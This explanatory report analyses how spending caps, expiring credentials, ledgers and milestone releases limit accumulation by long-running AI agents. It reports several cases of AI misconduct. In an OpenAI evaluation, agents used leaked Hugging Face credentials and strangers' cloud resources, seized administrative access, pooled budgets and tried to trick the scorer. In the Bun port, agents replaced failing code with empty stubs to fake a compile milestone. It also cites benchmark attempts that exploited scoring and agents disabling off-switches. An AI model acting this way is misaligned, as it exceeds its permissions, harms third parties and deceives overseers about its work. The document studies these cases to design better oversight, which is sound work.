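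METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and METR warns that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

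Many of the attackers had tasks that nobody could solve as set, and they wanted the automated scorer to accept a false solution. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A test score was therefore enough to motivate large-scale accumulation, even though the attackers weren't seeking wealth or power.

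The agents pooled notes, findings and tools on the board, where METR identified 5,855 files. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Agents also pooled their remaining run budgets, the amount of work each could do before it had to stop. The board's founder, whose task was impossible, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newer agent then organised work for hundreds of others and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. METR also found a few trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another in return for the same favour.

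Some of the resources belonged to outsiders. The agents kept data and credentials in a stranger's account at a storage service for several days, and they ran programs on computing capacity that another company had rented.

The table compares what the agents pooled with the limits described above. The comparison is an inference, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of safeguards.

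| What the agents pooled | Would a limit have counted it? |
|---|---|
| Notes, findings and code | A token budget counts the text that agents write and read, but not what it enables them to do |
| Credentials exposed on the internet | No, because leases and access charges cover only credentials that the owner's issuer hands out |
| Unused run budgets | Each run's budget counts them separately, so hundreds of agents can work on one project without any of them exceeding its budget |
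| Work passed to another agent with the same task | A budget for the task would count both agents together, but a budget for each run would not |
| Favours | No |
| Outsiders' storage and computing | No, because OpenAI didn't pay for it, although a record of outgoing traffic might have shown its use |

A shared cap on computing for the whole evaluation would not have helped much either. The agents were using computing that OpenAI had already assigned to them, so their total use could have stayed within the cap even though nobody had approved what they used it for.

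Smaller run budgets and expiring credentials might also have helped. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work, so smaller budgets would probably have reduced participation. But they would also have given a less complete measurement of what the models could do, which was the purpose of the test. Expiry dates could have made the exposed credentials useless before any agent found them. When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, some noticed that their credentials had stopped working and reported this to the board. But only Hugging Face and its users could have set those expiry dates. Periodic reviews would have come too late, because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running their first code at Hugging Face to gaining administrative access on several of its systems.

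Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but doubts that they ran out of budget. Activity fell sharply, but the files the agents had gathered stayed on the board. A week later, agents based on a different internal model found material left by earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. An expiry date on a run therefore needs a matching rule for everything the run has stored.

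This is one incident under unusual conditions, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In a later test, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its products. The incident is also little evidence about caps that software enforces. It mainly shows how hard it is to route every gain through one checkpoint, which much of OpenAI's response is an attempt to do. High-risk workloads may now reach internet material only through one controlled service, and two independent layers of software isolate them from other systems.

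OpenAI is also expanding a control that does assess purpose, monitoring software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that claim in hindsight and about its own product. Still, the agents often discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, so a monitor could have found evidence that no ledger would have recorded.

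### Money that earns money

Even if the ledger records everything, its charges can be too low, as some were in Mohammadi's simulations. An owner can fix that by setting them more cautiously. But a charge that was right at first can also become too low later, because what the agent acquired has grown in value.

Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000, and the agent earns 5% a month and reinvests everything. After two years it has $10,000 × 1.05²⁴, or about $32,000. The table shows what three caps would do.

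| Cap | Effect |
|---|---|
| $10,000 on payments minus receipts | Never stops the growth |
| $10,000 on all payments | Stops the agent from reinvesting after its first purchase, unless the purchase grows by itself |
| $15,000 on holdings | Takes effect in month 9 |

If the agent buys shares in a fund that reinvests its own profits, the ledger records only one payment, of $10,000. A cap on all payments would also hinder ordinary trade, since a shop couldn't restock with the money its customers paid. Only the cap on holdings works in every case. Under that cap, the agent has $15,513 in month 9, so it hands $513 to its owner, then $750 in each later month.

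A return of 5% a month compounds to about 80% a year, which few agents will achieve. At 1% a month, the $10,000 becomes about $12,700 in two years, and the owner may not need to worry.

A cap on holdings depends on someone knowing what the holdings are worth. The price of a fund is public, but nobody publishes the value of a customer list or a small company. The ledger could record the purchase price, which is exact but doesn't rise when the holding gains value, or an estimate, which may be wrong.

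### Measuring power in general

An owner who can't list and value every holding might prefer a single measure of what the agent can do. Researchers have proposed such measures for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. Their main concern was side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands on its shortest route.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state of the world after an action with a baseline, meaning the state that serves as the point of comparison. For any two states, R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average, over all states x, of

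max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0).

Relative reachability is a poor measure of accumulation because it penalizes an agent only for losing access to states. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, and one that breaks a hundred vases loses many more states. The formula ignores gains by replacing negative differences with zero. When the warehouse pipeline acquires premises, it can reach new states, but the penalty covers only the options that its spending closed off.

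Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which counts gains as well. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which need not resemble the agent's task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(action) is the best score the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking the action. The penalty adds up the changes:

penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

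The agent's reward for an action is then its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids an imminent shutdown becomes more able than it would otherwise have been, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes more broadly that an agent with this penalty also has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself.

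Here are illustrative figures for the month 3 rental contract, on the assumption that the landlord's offer ends that day.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable if the pipeline does nothing | Attainable if it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Store goods | 2 | 6 |
| Ship goods | 3 | 5 |
| House computing hardware | 1 | 4 |

The penalty is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and the scale is 6, so the ratio is 1.5. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, signing reduces the reward by about 1 point. A measure that counted only losses would give a penalty of zero.

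Unlike an itemised cap, this measure needs no list of resources. A script or a carrier's goodwill counts if it makes some auxiliary goal easier. The goals can be arbitrary. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, five randomly generated goals were enough to make agents avoid a side effect that nobody had described to them. But those simulations used small grids, with five possible moves and at most 20 steps. To apply the measure to the warehouse, somebody would have to estimate how well the pipeline could pursue each goal from every situation it might reach.

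#### Which baseline to use over many steps

A penalty also depends on its baseline, and each of the usual choices causes trouble over a long project.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. An agent that compares each state with the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

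A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but it can make an agent undo its own work. In another simulated world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

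Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Over many steps, however, this works much like a monthly spending limit that resets. If an agent's abilities grow by 5% a month, its penalty ratio each month is 0.05, which a modest monthly reward can outweigh every time. After two years, its abilities are 3.2 times what they were at the start. The monthly ratios add up to 1.2, whereas gaining the same ability in a single step would have produced a ratio of 2.2. Slow growth is penalized less in total because each month's penalty is scaled to the agent's ability at the time.

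Preparatory actions can escape the penalty almost entirely. If the landlord's offer stays open for another month, a pipeline that does nothing today can still sign next month, so its attainable scores hardly differ from those of a pipeline that signs now. With scores of 5.9, 4.9 and 3.9 for doing nothing, the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 0.02. Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness in an agent that can disable its off-switch in either of its first two steps. Disabling it at the first step brings a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give about 250 at the settings they used. The version of their method that looked only one step ahead failed their shutdown test for this reason. Their remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each option and compare the results. For a 36-month contract, the simulation would have to look years ahead.

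Later critics questioned the baselines. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If the warehouse pipeline did nothing in December, for example, it would not pay the rent. The paper also examines when undoing an action is desirable. A pipeline that gives back its nine idle credentials is undoing its earlier actions, as its owner wants. Turner and colleagues' formula would penalize the pipeline both for gaining a credential and for returning it, because each changes what it can do.

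More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to choose λ better by adjusting it while the agent operates, and derives a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A limit on the rate still lets the total grow with the number of actions. For example, a 1% rate over 10,000 actions allows about 100 bad outcomes.

A more basic advantage of itemised caps is that, when software outside the agent enforces them, they don't depend on the agent pursuing its intended reward. Attainable utility preservation does, because it puts the penalty into the reward that the agent learns to maximise. An agent that had learned some other aim, or that a thief had redirected, would have no reason to respect the penalty. Turner and colleagues were addressing a different problem, in which designers write the wrong reward and the agent pursues it faithfully. In principle an owner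 could combine the two approaches by charging each action to the ledger according to its estimated effect on what the agent can do, but an error in the estimate would then be like any other error in setting charges.

### One account for many agents

A budget that passes from an agent to its helpers covers every agent in a chain of delegation. The 1,200 agents on the message board were not linked by delegation. OpenAI had launched them as separate runs, and they began to cooperate only afterwards, so a budget passed on this way would have treated them as unrelated.

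An owner can deal with this by attaching the account to the organisation, as Mohammadi does with the top ledger of three. OpenAI ran all 1,200 agents, so one ledger could have covered them. This works only if the ledger can identify who is acting. In May and June, many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the service where the first message boards appeared, and a ledger that identified agents by that credential would have recorded them as a single user. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads in early July. The agents also had trouble with identity among themselves, and after one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published keys for signing their messages.

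An organisation's ledger doesn't cover agents that belong to someone else. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If the warehouse pipeline and a supplier's agent exchanged favours, each owner's ledger would show only part of what the two had gathered. A bank or marketplace that both agents used might have a fuller record, but no single party would have the total.

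An owner can attach the account to the project so that a new model inherits the old model's ledger, but accounts and expiry dates do not apply to what a model learned in training. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that hosted the earlier board, which erased its messages. Agents built a new board two days later. OpenAI says that it had trained the main model involved while agents were using the earlier boards, and that training rewarded improvised communication in rare cases. The habit survived the deletion because it was in the model.

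### What renewals give back

A long project needs renewals, and people seldom refuse them. If an approver refused 13.6% of unjustified renewals, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the agent would get a little over six renewals on average before the first refusal and would have a 17% chance of getting twelve in a row. With a monthly budget of $10,000, it could spend more than $60,000 on average before the first refusal. Testers judging commands are only a rough guide to managers judging budgets. The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent, and an approver who has fallen into the habit of approving will do worse.

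A defender can reply that a renewal doesn't have to reset the count, as Dakota's amended mandates show. An owner can also put the monthly renewals under a yearly cap that the monthly approver can't raise. Twelve careless approvals of $10,000 then add up to $120,000 at most, whatever the agent writes in its requests. Somebody can still raise the yearly cap, so the premise is never permanently secure, but the owner then makes only one such decision a year and can see the whole total when making it.

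Approvals have no such effect on uncapped resources. If a project isn't renewed, the agent keeps its notes, its code and any outside account the owner doesn't know about, and it can use them once it gets a new budget.

### The bound that remains

Mohammadi states the guarantee narrowly. The irreversibility budget keeps the sum of declared charges within the limit under four assumptions:

- the system can verify which agent, workflow and organisation is acting;
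- everyone who spends from a ledger sees the same current balance;
- repeating a reservation or a confirmation has no further effect;
- the charges come from specifications that the owner can trust.

The guarantee doesn't cover actual losses, because the charges may be too low. Mohammadi adds that the owner has to trust other things besides the ledger, including the software around each tool, the service that sets the charges, and the process that assigns each action to an account.

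The same approach works for money, computing and credentials. Regardless of their aims, agents that share an account cannot obtain more of a counted resource than the cap plus any amount people explicitly add. This holds as long as agents can get the resource only through the software that checks the cap, and renewals don't reset the count. Both conditions concern the owner's systems, so the owner can test them without knowing the agents' aims.

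This bound can prevent a particular harm only if the harm needs a counted resource. The warehouse company could have kept its exposure below $150,000 this way, even with an evaluator that approved every plan. If OpenAI had capped all spending and computing time in its evaluation, the agents could still have shared their notes and used strangers' credentials. A tight cap may even push an agent towards uncounted resources, since it can still get those.

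## Long projects that limits obstruct

A cap applies whatever an agent's purpose, so it can also stop projects that the owner wants, such as the second warehouse. An agent that answers customers' emails may never come near its limits, but long projects often do, for reasons that vary by project.

### Five ways to collide with a limit

| What the project requires | Example | Limit that gets in the way |
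|---|---|---|
| Large costs at the start | Setting up the Stockholm café | A monthly spending cap |
| A contract longer than any approval period | Three years of computing capacity at a discount | A ban on commitments beyond the next renewal |
| Access that must never lapse | Renewing a company's website certificates | Expiring permissions |
| Resources that nobody can estimate in advance | Translating a large program into another programming language | A lifetime cap |
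| Accumulation before any output | Opening the second warehouse | A cap on holdings, or a charge for access |

Mona spent about 281,500 of the Stockholm café's 300,000 kronor in less than three months. Twelve equal monthly caps would have allowed at most 75,000 kronor in that time, and the café might never have opened. A single annual cap of 300,000 kronor would have allowed all of that spending.

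For the computing contract, suppose a company can rent capacity for $1,000 a month and leave at any time, or pay $600 a month if it commits for three years. Over three years, the commitment costs $21,600 and the flexible arrangement costs $36,000. An agent that can't commit beyond its next monthly renewal has to take the flexible arrangement, which costs less only if the company stops renting within 21 months.

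Browsers warn visitors away from a website whose security certificate has expired, so a company may use an agent to renew its certificates. If the agent's permission is on a 30-day lease and the person who renews it is on holiday, the permission lapses, which may soon take the website down. Renewing certificates early helps. If the agent replaces each one 20 days before it expires, the company has 20 days to notice the lapse.

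The second warehouse can't store anything until it has premises, a carrier and write access to the inventory. A cap of two credentials would therefore stop the project permanently, and a charge for access would accumulate for months before the warehouse handled any goods.

### Eleven days of translating code

Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, agents translated it into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how they did it. Sumner is an interested party who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in 2025 and made the model the agents ran on, an early version of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) found independent signs that a copy of Claude Code already contained the Rust version.

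| What the port used | Amount |
|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days |
| Supervising engineers | 1 |
| Workflows, meaning scripted loops in which some agents write and others review | About 50 |
| Agents running at once | About 64 at peak |
| Commits, meaning saved changes to the code | 6,502 |
| Tokens read for the first time | 5.9 billion |
| Tokens written | 690 million |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | About $165,000 |

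Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have attempted it.

The port cost about $15,000 a day on average. A limit of $300 a day, like the one in the example of layered limits, would have spread the same spending over 550 days, and the warehouse pipeline's limit of $10,000 a month would have spread it over 17 months.

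Nobody could have set an accurate cap at the start. Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether the model could do the job and didn't expect it to work. The workflow first translated three of the 1,448 files to check the process, but this trial couldn't reveal the problems that came from joining everything together. After the agents had written all the code, none of it worked, and once they had untangled circular dependencies between its parts, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days. Most of the eleven days went into making it work, so a budget based on the writing stage would probably have run out long before the tests passed.

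Some limits would barely have obstructed the port. Thirty-day permissions would have outlasted the run. The port used one code repository, a rented machine and the company's test servers, and Sumner mentions no long contracts or new accounts, so a cap on outstanding commitments would not have restricted it. Approving each workflow would have required four or five decisions a day from an engineer who was already watching the workflows closely. Approving each commit would have required 6,502 decisions, or about 60 hours of work at the 33 seconds that reviewers needed with Hossain and colleagues' most effective screen.

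The port also needed limits. Early on, agents ran commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner changed their instructions to forbid those commands. For the heaviest tests, which could start about 10,000 processes, Sumner wanted stronger isolation than instructions could provide and used the operating system to cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

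### Stopping in the middle

Caps usually take effect while work is still under way. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that operating systems impose limits on a process from outside and treat its end as an event. They have no way to weigh what the process would achieve if it continued. Neither does a spending cap. It stops the warehouse pipeline in month 12, after the project has spent $88,000 of a planned $96,000, just as it would stop a pipeline that had achieved nothing.

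The loss from a stop depends on how much work the agent has saved. The Bun agents committed their work file by file, at an average cost of about $25 per commit. If a cap had stopped all 64 agents at once and each had lost one commit's worth of work, the loss would have been about $1,600, or 1% of the total cost. This is a rough figure, since some commits cost far more than others. Even with the work saved, Bun's users would have gained nothing if the run had stopped for good when the writing was finished.

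Stopping an agent partway through a task can also leave things worse than before it started. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, staff may look in the wrong place for the other half. Before such a step begins, the ledger should reserve enough budget to finish or reverse it. Chen and colleagues' recovery account does something similar for interrupted subtasks.

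An owner who reaches a cap should compare the remaining cost with the value of the finished project. The pipeline needs $8,000 more in month 12, so the company should finish it if doing so is worth more than $8,000, whatever the first $88,000 achieved. But the estimate of the remaining cost often comes from the agent, and if it's too low, the project can seem nearly finished for months.

### How well models predict their own costs

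Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can predict how much of a resource they will use. They ran five models on four kinds of task and recorded each attempt in full. They then replayed each one up to every turn except the last, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because they asked afterwards, the tokens spent on estimating did not count towards the task's usage. Most combinations of model and task produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates.

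The tasks were:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a limit of 2,500 tokens;
- Search-R1, questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens;
- SWE-bench, repairs to real software, with a limit of 160 turns;
- a simulated manufacturer that an agent runs for 24 weeks, with limits on cost, time and storage space.

All five models tended to underestimate on all four tasks, and their ranges were too low more often than too high at every stage of the work. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at estimating (the correlation was about 0.35). The table shows the results on SWE-bench, and its last column covers only successful attempts.

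| Model | Tasks completed | Ranges that contained the actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

If an agent proposes its own project budget, the owner should therefore expect the project to run out of money. The study gives the direction of the error but no reliable multiplier to correct it. In the simulated company, projecting the average cost so far over the remaining weeks often predicted cumulative cost as well as the models did. A ledger can make this projection without asking the agent. After three months at $8,000 a month, it would correctly project another $72,000 for the warehouse pipeline's remaining nine months, but it would miss the $104,000 of rent still outstanding at the end of the year.

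The models were also slow to recognise failure. On attempts that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the work. Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping an attempt at the first declaration of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An owner reviewing a project can reasonably take an agent's warning much more seriously than its reassurance.

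Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish a puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But the ranges it estimated contained the true figure only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Models trained on one task kept 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another.

These tasks are much shorter than a real project. The software repairs took Opus about 12 turns on average. An attempt that exceeded its limit counted as a failure, so the study doesn't measure the value of partial work. Longer work may be harder to budget for. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks where attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens and no setup succeeded on its first try more than 30% of the time. If retries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success would take an average of at least 3.3 attempts, or at least about 91 million tokens. A cap that covers one typical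 attempt would stop most of these projects before they succeeded.

### Spending before the money expires

Limits that reset can also change how people spend. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Liebman and Mahoney studied US federal agencies, most of whose money expires at the end of the fiscal year. An agency doesn't know what needs will arise, so it has reason to hold some money back. If it doesn't need that money by the end of the year, it can spend it on a weaker project or lose it.

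The study covered federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The last week therefore accounted for about 8.8% of the year's contract spending (4.9 / (51 + 4.9)), compared with an average of about 1.8% for each of the other weeks.

An agency might sensibly wait to spend until it knows what it needs, so a year-end rush in spending doesn't prove waste. Liebman and Mahoney therefore compared quality ratings for major information technology projects worth about $130 billion. Projects from the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. The comparison is observational, so late projects may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with agencies using up money on weaker ideas. The Department of Justice, which could carry over unused money for later technology spending, had only a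 small year-end rush in that area, though evidence from one department is suggestive at most.

Liebman and Mahoney recommend letting agencies carry over unspent money. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they suggest that Congress promise not to take this money back or cut later budgets because of it, since agencies would otherwise not carry money over. They accept that Congress would lose some control and that officials might put off decisions, but they think the gains are worth it.

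An agent has no department to protect, but its circumstances can still give it a reason to spend its whole budget. A planner that sees both its remaining allowance and its expiry date may treat unused money as wasted, and an owner who bases next month's limit on last month's spending rewards an agent for using everything. Whether agents respond this way is untested. The people who run agents do have budgets to defend, so they may rush to spend even if the agents don't. The warehouse pipeline leaves $2,000 of its limit unused each month, and a manager afraid of losing that amount could have the pipeline buy $24,000 of unneeded supplies and services in a year without breaking a limit.

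### Contracts longer than a budget

Annual budgets also make long contracts difficult. Suppose a supplier needs $100,000 of special equipment to fill a five-year order. If the agency can promise only one year, the supplier has to recover the whole $100,000 in that year's price or risk losing it.

US law lets agencies sign some contracts for up to five years to avoid this. A civilian agency can set aside money for the first year plus the estimated cost of ending the contract early. If Congress doesn't fund a later year, the agency cancels the contract and pays the supplier up to an agreed ceiling. The ceiling falls each year as the supplier recovers its costs. In the example, it might be $80,000 after the first year, $60,000 after the second and nothing after the fifth.

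Multi-year authority transfers well to agents because it is mostly accounting. An owner can approve an allocation that lasts as long as the contract, and the ledger can charge the contract's residual loss. The annual review is harder to reproduce, because Congress has to pass spending laws, whereas an owner can let a contract run on without looking at it again. The owner could require a decision each year before the ledger releases the next year's payments. The year-end rush comes from unspent money expiring, so preventing it requires carry-over rather than multi-year authority.

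### The warehouse under three regimes

The warehouse project runs into several of these limits at once. Suppose the company tries three sets of limits on the same plan, in which the pipeline would spend $8,000 a month and sign the 36-month contract in month 3.

Under the first arrangement, the pipeline has a $10,000 monthly cap on payments and 30-day permissions, and the owner renews only the credentials needed for the next month's work. Under the second, it has a $90,000 lifetime cap and credentials that don't expire, and the ledger charges the full amount of each commitment when it is signed.

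Under the third, the owner releases money at milestones:

1. At the start, the owner releases $16,000 for months 1 and 2. The milestone is a shortlist of premises with the full cost of each.
2. At the first review, the owner approves a separate $144,000 that can pay only the chosen landlord, and releases $16,000 for other costs in months 3 to 6. The milestone is premises that are ready to use.
3. At the second review, the owner releases $24,000 for other costs in months 7 to 12.

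At each review, the owner also removes credentials that the next stage doesn't need. The table again assumes that the pipeline gains one credential a month and never needs more than three at once. It counts all approvals after the start except the one that each new credential needs under every regime.

| | Monthly cap, 30-day permissions | $90,000 lifetime cap, commitments charged | Milestones and a separate rent allocation |
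|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contract in month 3 | Goes ahead without a separate decision | Refused | Goes ahead after the owner approves $144,000 |
| Warehouse open by December | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exposure in December | $200,000 | $56,000 | $200,000 |
| Credentials in December | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Most the pipeline can bind the company to before another approval | No maximum | $90,000 | $16,000, then $176,000, then $200,000 |
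| Approvals after the start | 21 | 0 | 3, at two reviews |

The first regime requires the most approvals, but none of them covers the largest commitment. The monthly cap can even favour more expensive arrangements. If the warehouse needs shelving, an $18,000 purchase exceeds the cap, but renting the same shelves for 36 months at $700 a month stays under it and costs $25,200 in total.

The longest contract that the lifetime cap could accept in month 3 is 17 months, which would leave $2,000 for everything else. If nobody reconsiders the project after the refusal, the pipeline may keep spending $4,000 a month on its other preparations. By December it would have spent $56,000 on a warehouse it can't open. The owner can avoid this by pausing the whole project when an essential step is refused. Raising the cap to $200,000 would take one approval and let the project finish.

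Milestones lead to the same exposure as the monthly cap, but the owner has approved all of it and could have stopped after two months, with $16,000 spent. Milestones protect the owner much less once the lease is signed. If the company abandoned the warehouse at the end of month 10, it would save the $8,000 meant for other costs in the last two months but still owe $112,000 of rent. Adding 30-day permissions would reduce the number of credentials from eight to three but would require the 21 renewals.

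### Milestones that an agent can fake

Releasing money at milestones works only if there is reliable evidence that the agent has reached them. When Sumner asked the Bun agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but did nothing. If money had depended on that milestone, the agents would have received it. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject suspicious workarounds, and checked by hand that the tests were running before accepting the final result. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Bhati reports that 13.8% of attempts in SWE-Marathon exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

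Evidence that a milestone has been reached should come from someone other than the agent. A landlord's written offer is better evidence than the pipeline's statement that it has found premises. But even a genuine milestone shows only that the pipeline did what the stage required. The pipeline may also have opened accounts or bought services that the milestone doesn't cover, so the review has to include the ledger.

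A project divided into larger stages needs fewer approvals, but each stage leaves more room for accumulation. With a single stage, the scheme is a lifetime cap.

### Reserves

Since agents tend to underestimate what they need, projects need some spare money. Letting unspent money carry over is one way to provide it, and removes the reason to rush to spend it. If the warehouse pipeline keeps its unused $2,000 each month, it will have $22,000 by the start of month 12. It could then spend $32,000 that month, more than three times its $10,000 monthly limit, though the year's total still can't exceed $120,000. If the owner limited the reserve to one month's allowance, the pipeline could spend at most $20,000 in a month.

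The owner can also hold the reserve and release it on request, as with Mohammadi's separate allocation for extra actions. This prevents the pipeline from accumulating a large sum, but the owner must again approve requests.

Liebman and Mahoney's advice not to take back carried-over money fits agents less well than government agencies. Congress needs to promise not to reclaim the money because officials will otherwise spend it early. An owner can usually reclaim an agent's reserve without causing early spending, unless the planner has learned to expect the loss. Money left over from a finished stage should normally go back to the owner, because otherwise each milestone adds to a fund that has no approved purpose.

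### Break clauses and permanent access

With the break clause considered earlier, the ledger charges only $24,000 for the warehouse. Under the $90,000 lifetime cap, the pipeline could sign the contract in month 3 and run until the end of month 8, when spending plus the cost of leaving the contract would reach $88,000. The cap would stop the pipeline in month 9 with enough money left to leave the contract.

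The lower charge also lets the pipeline sign more contracts. Under a $150,000 limit on outstanding commitments, the pipeline could hold one lease like this without the clause or six with it. Six leases would be charged at $144,000 and would give the pipeline six sets of premises and a rent bill of $24,000 a month. The charge accurately measures the cost of leaving but not what the pipeline can do while it stays, so the owner also needs to limit the number of premises the pipeline may hold.

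If a permission must never lapse, the owner can move it to the agent's permanent baseline, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. The certificate agent could keep the right to renew existing certificates but have to request the right to issue one for a new website. This exception makes sense when the permission is narrow and a lapse would do more harm than misuse. But if a company approves one addition every three months, the agent has twelve more permanent permissions after three years. The owner can cap the number of permissions in the baseline, so that adding one when it is full requires removing another, and have each one expire after a year unless a review keeps it.

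### Saved work

Saving work reduces what is lost when a limit cuts an agent off. The Bun port kept its translation rules, notes on memory use and lists of errors in files, so any agent could pick up where another had stopped. After a false start, the workflows resumed instead of beginning again. With records like these, an owner can set tighter caps and shorter permissions, because a refusal only delays the work.

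What an agent has gathered also remains in its saved files after its budget runs out, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. A project's saved state should therefore contain no live credentials and should stay attached to the project's ledger. Without the ledger, a new pipeline could resume from the warehouse pipeline's files the day after the $90,000 cap stopped the first one, and spend another $90,000.
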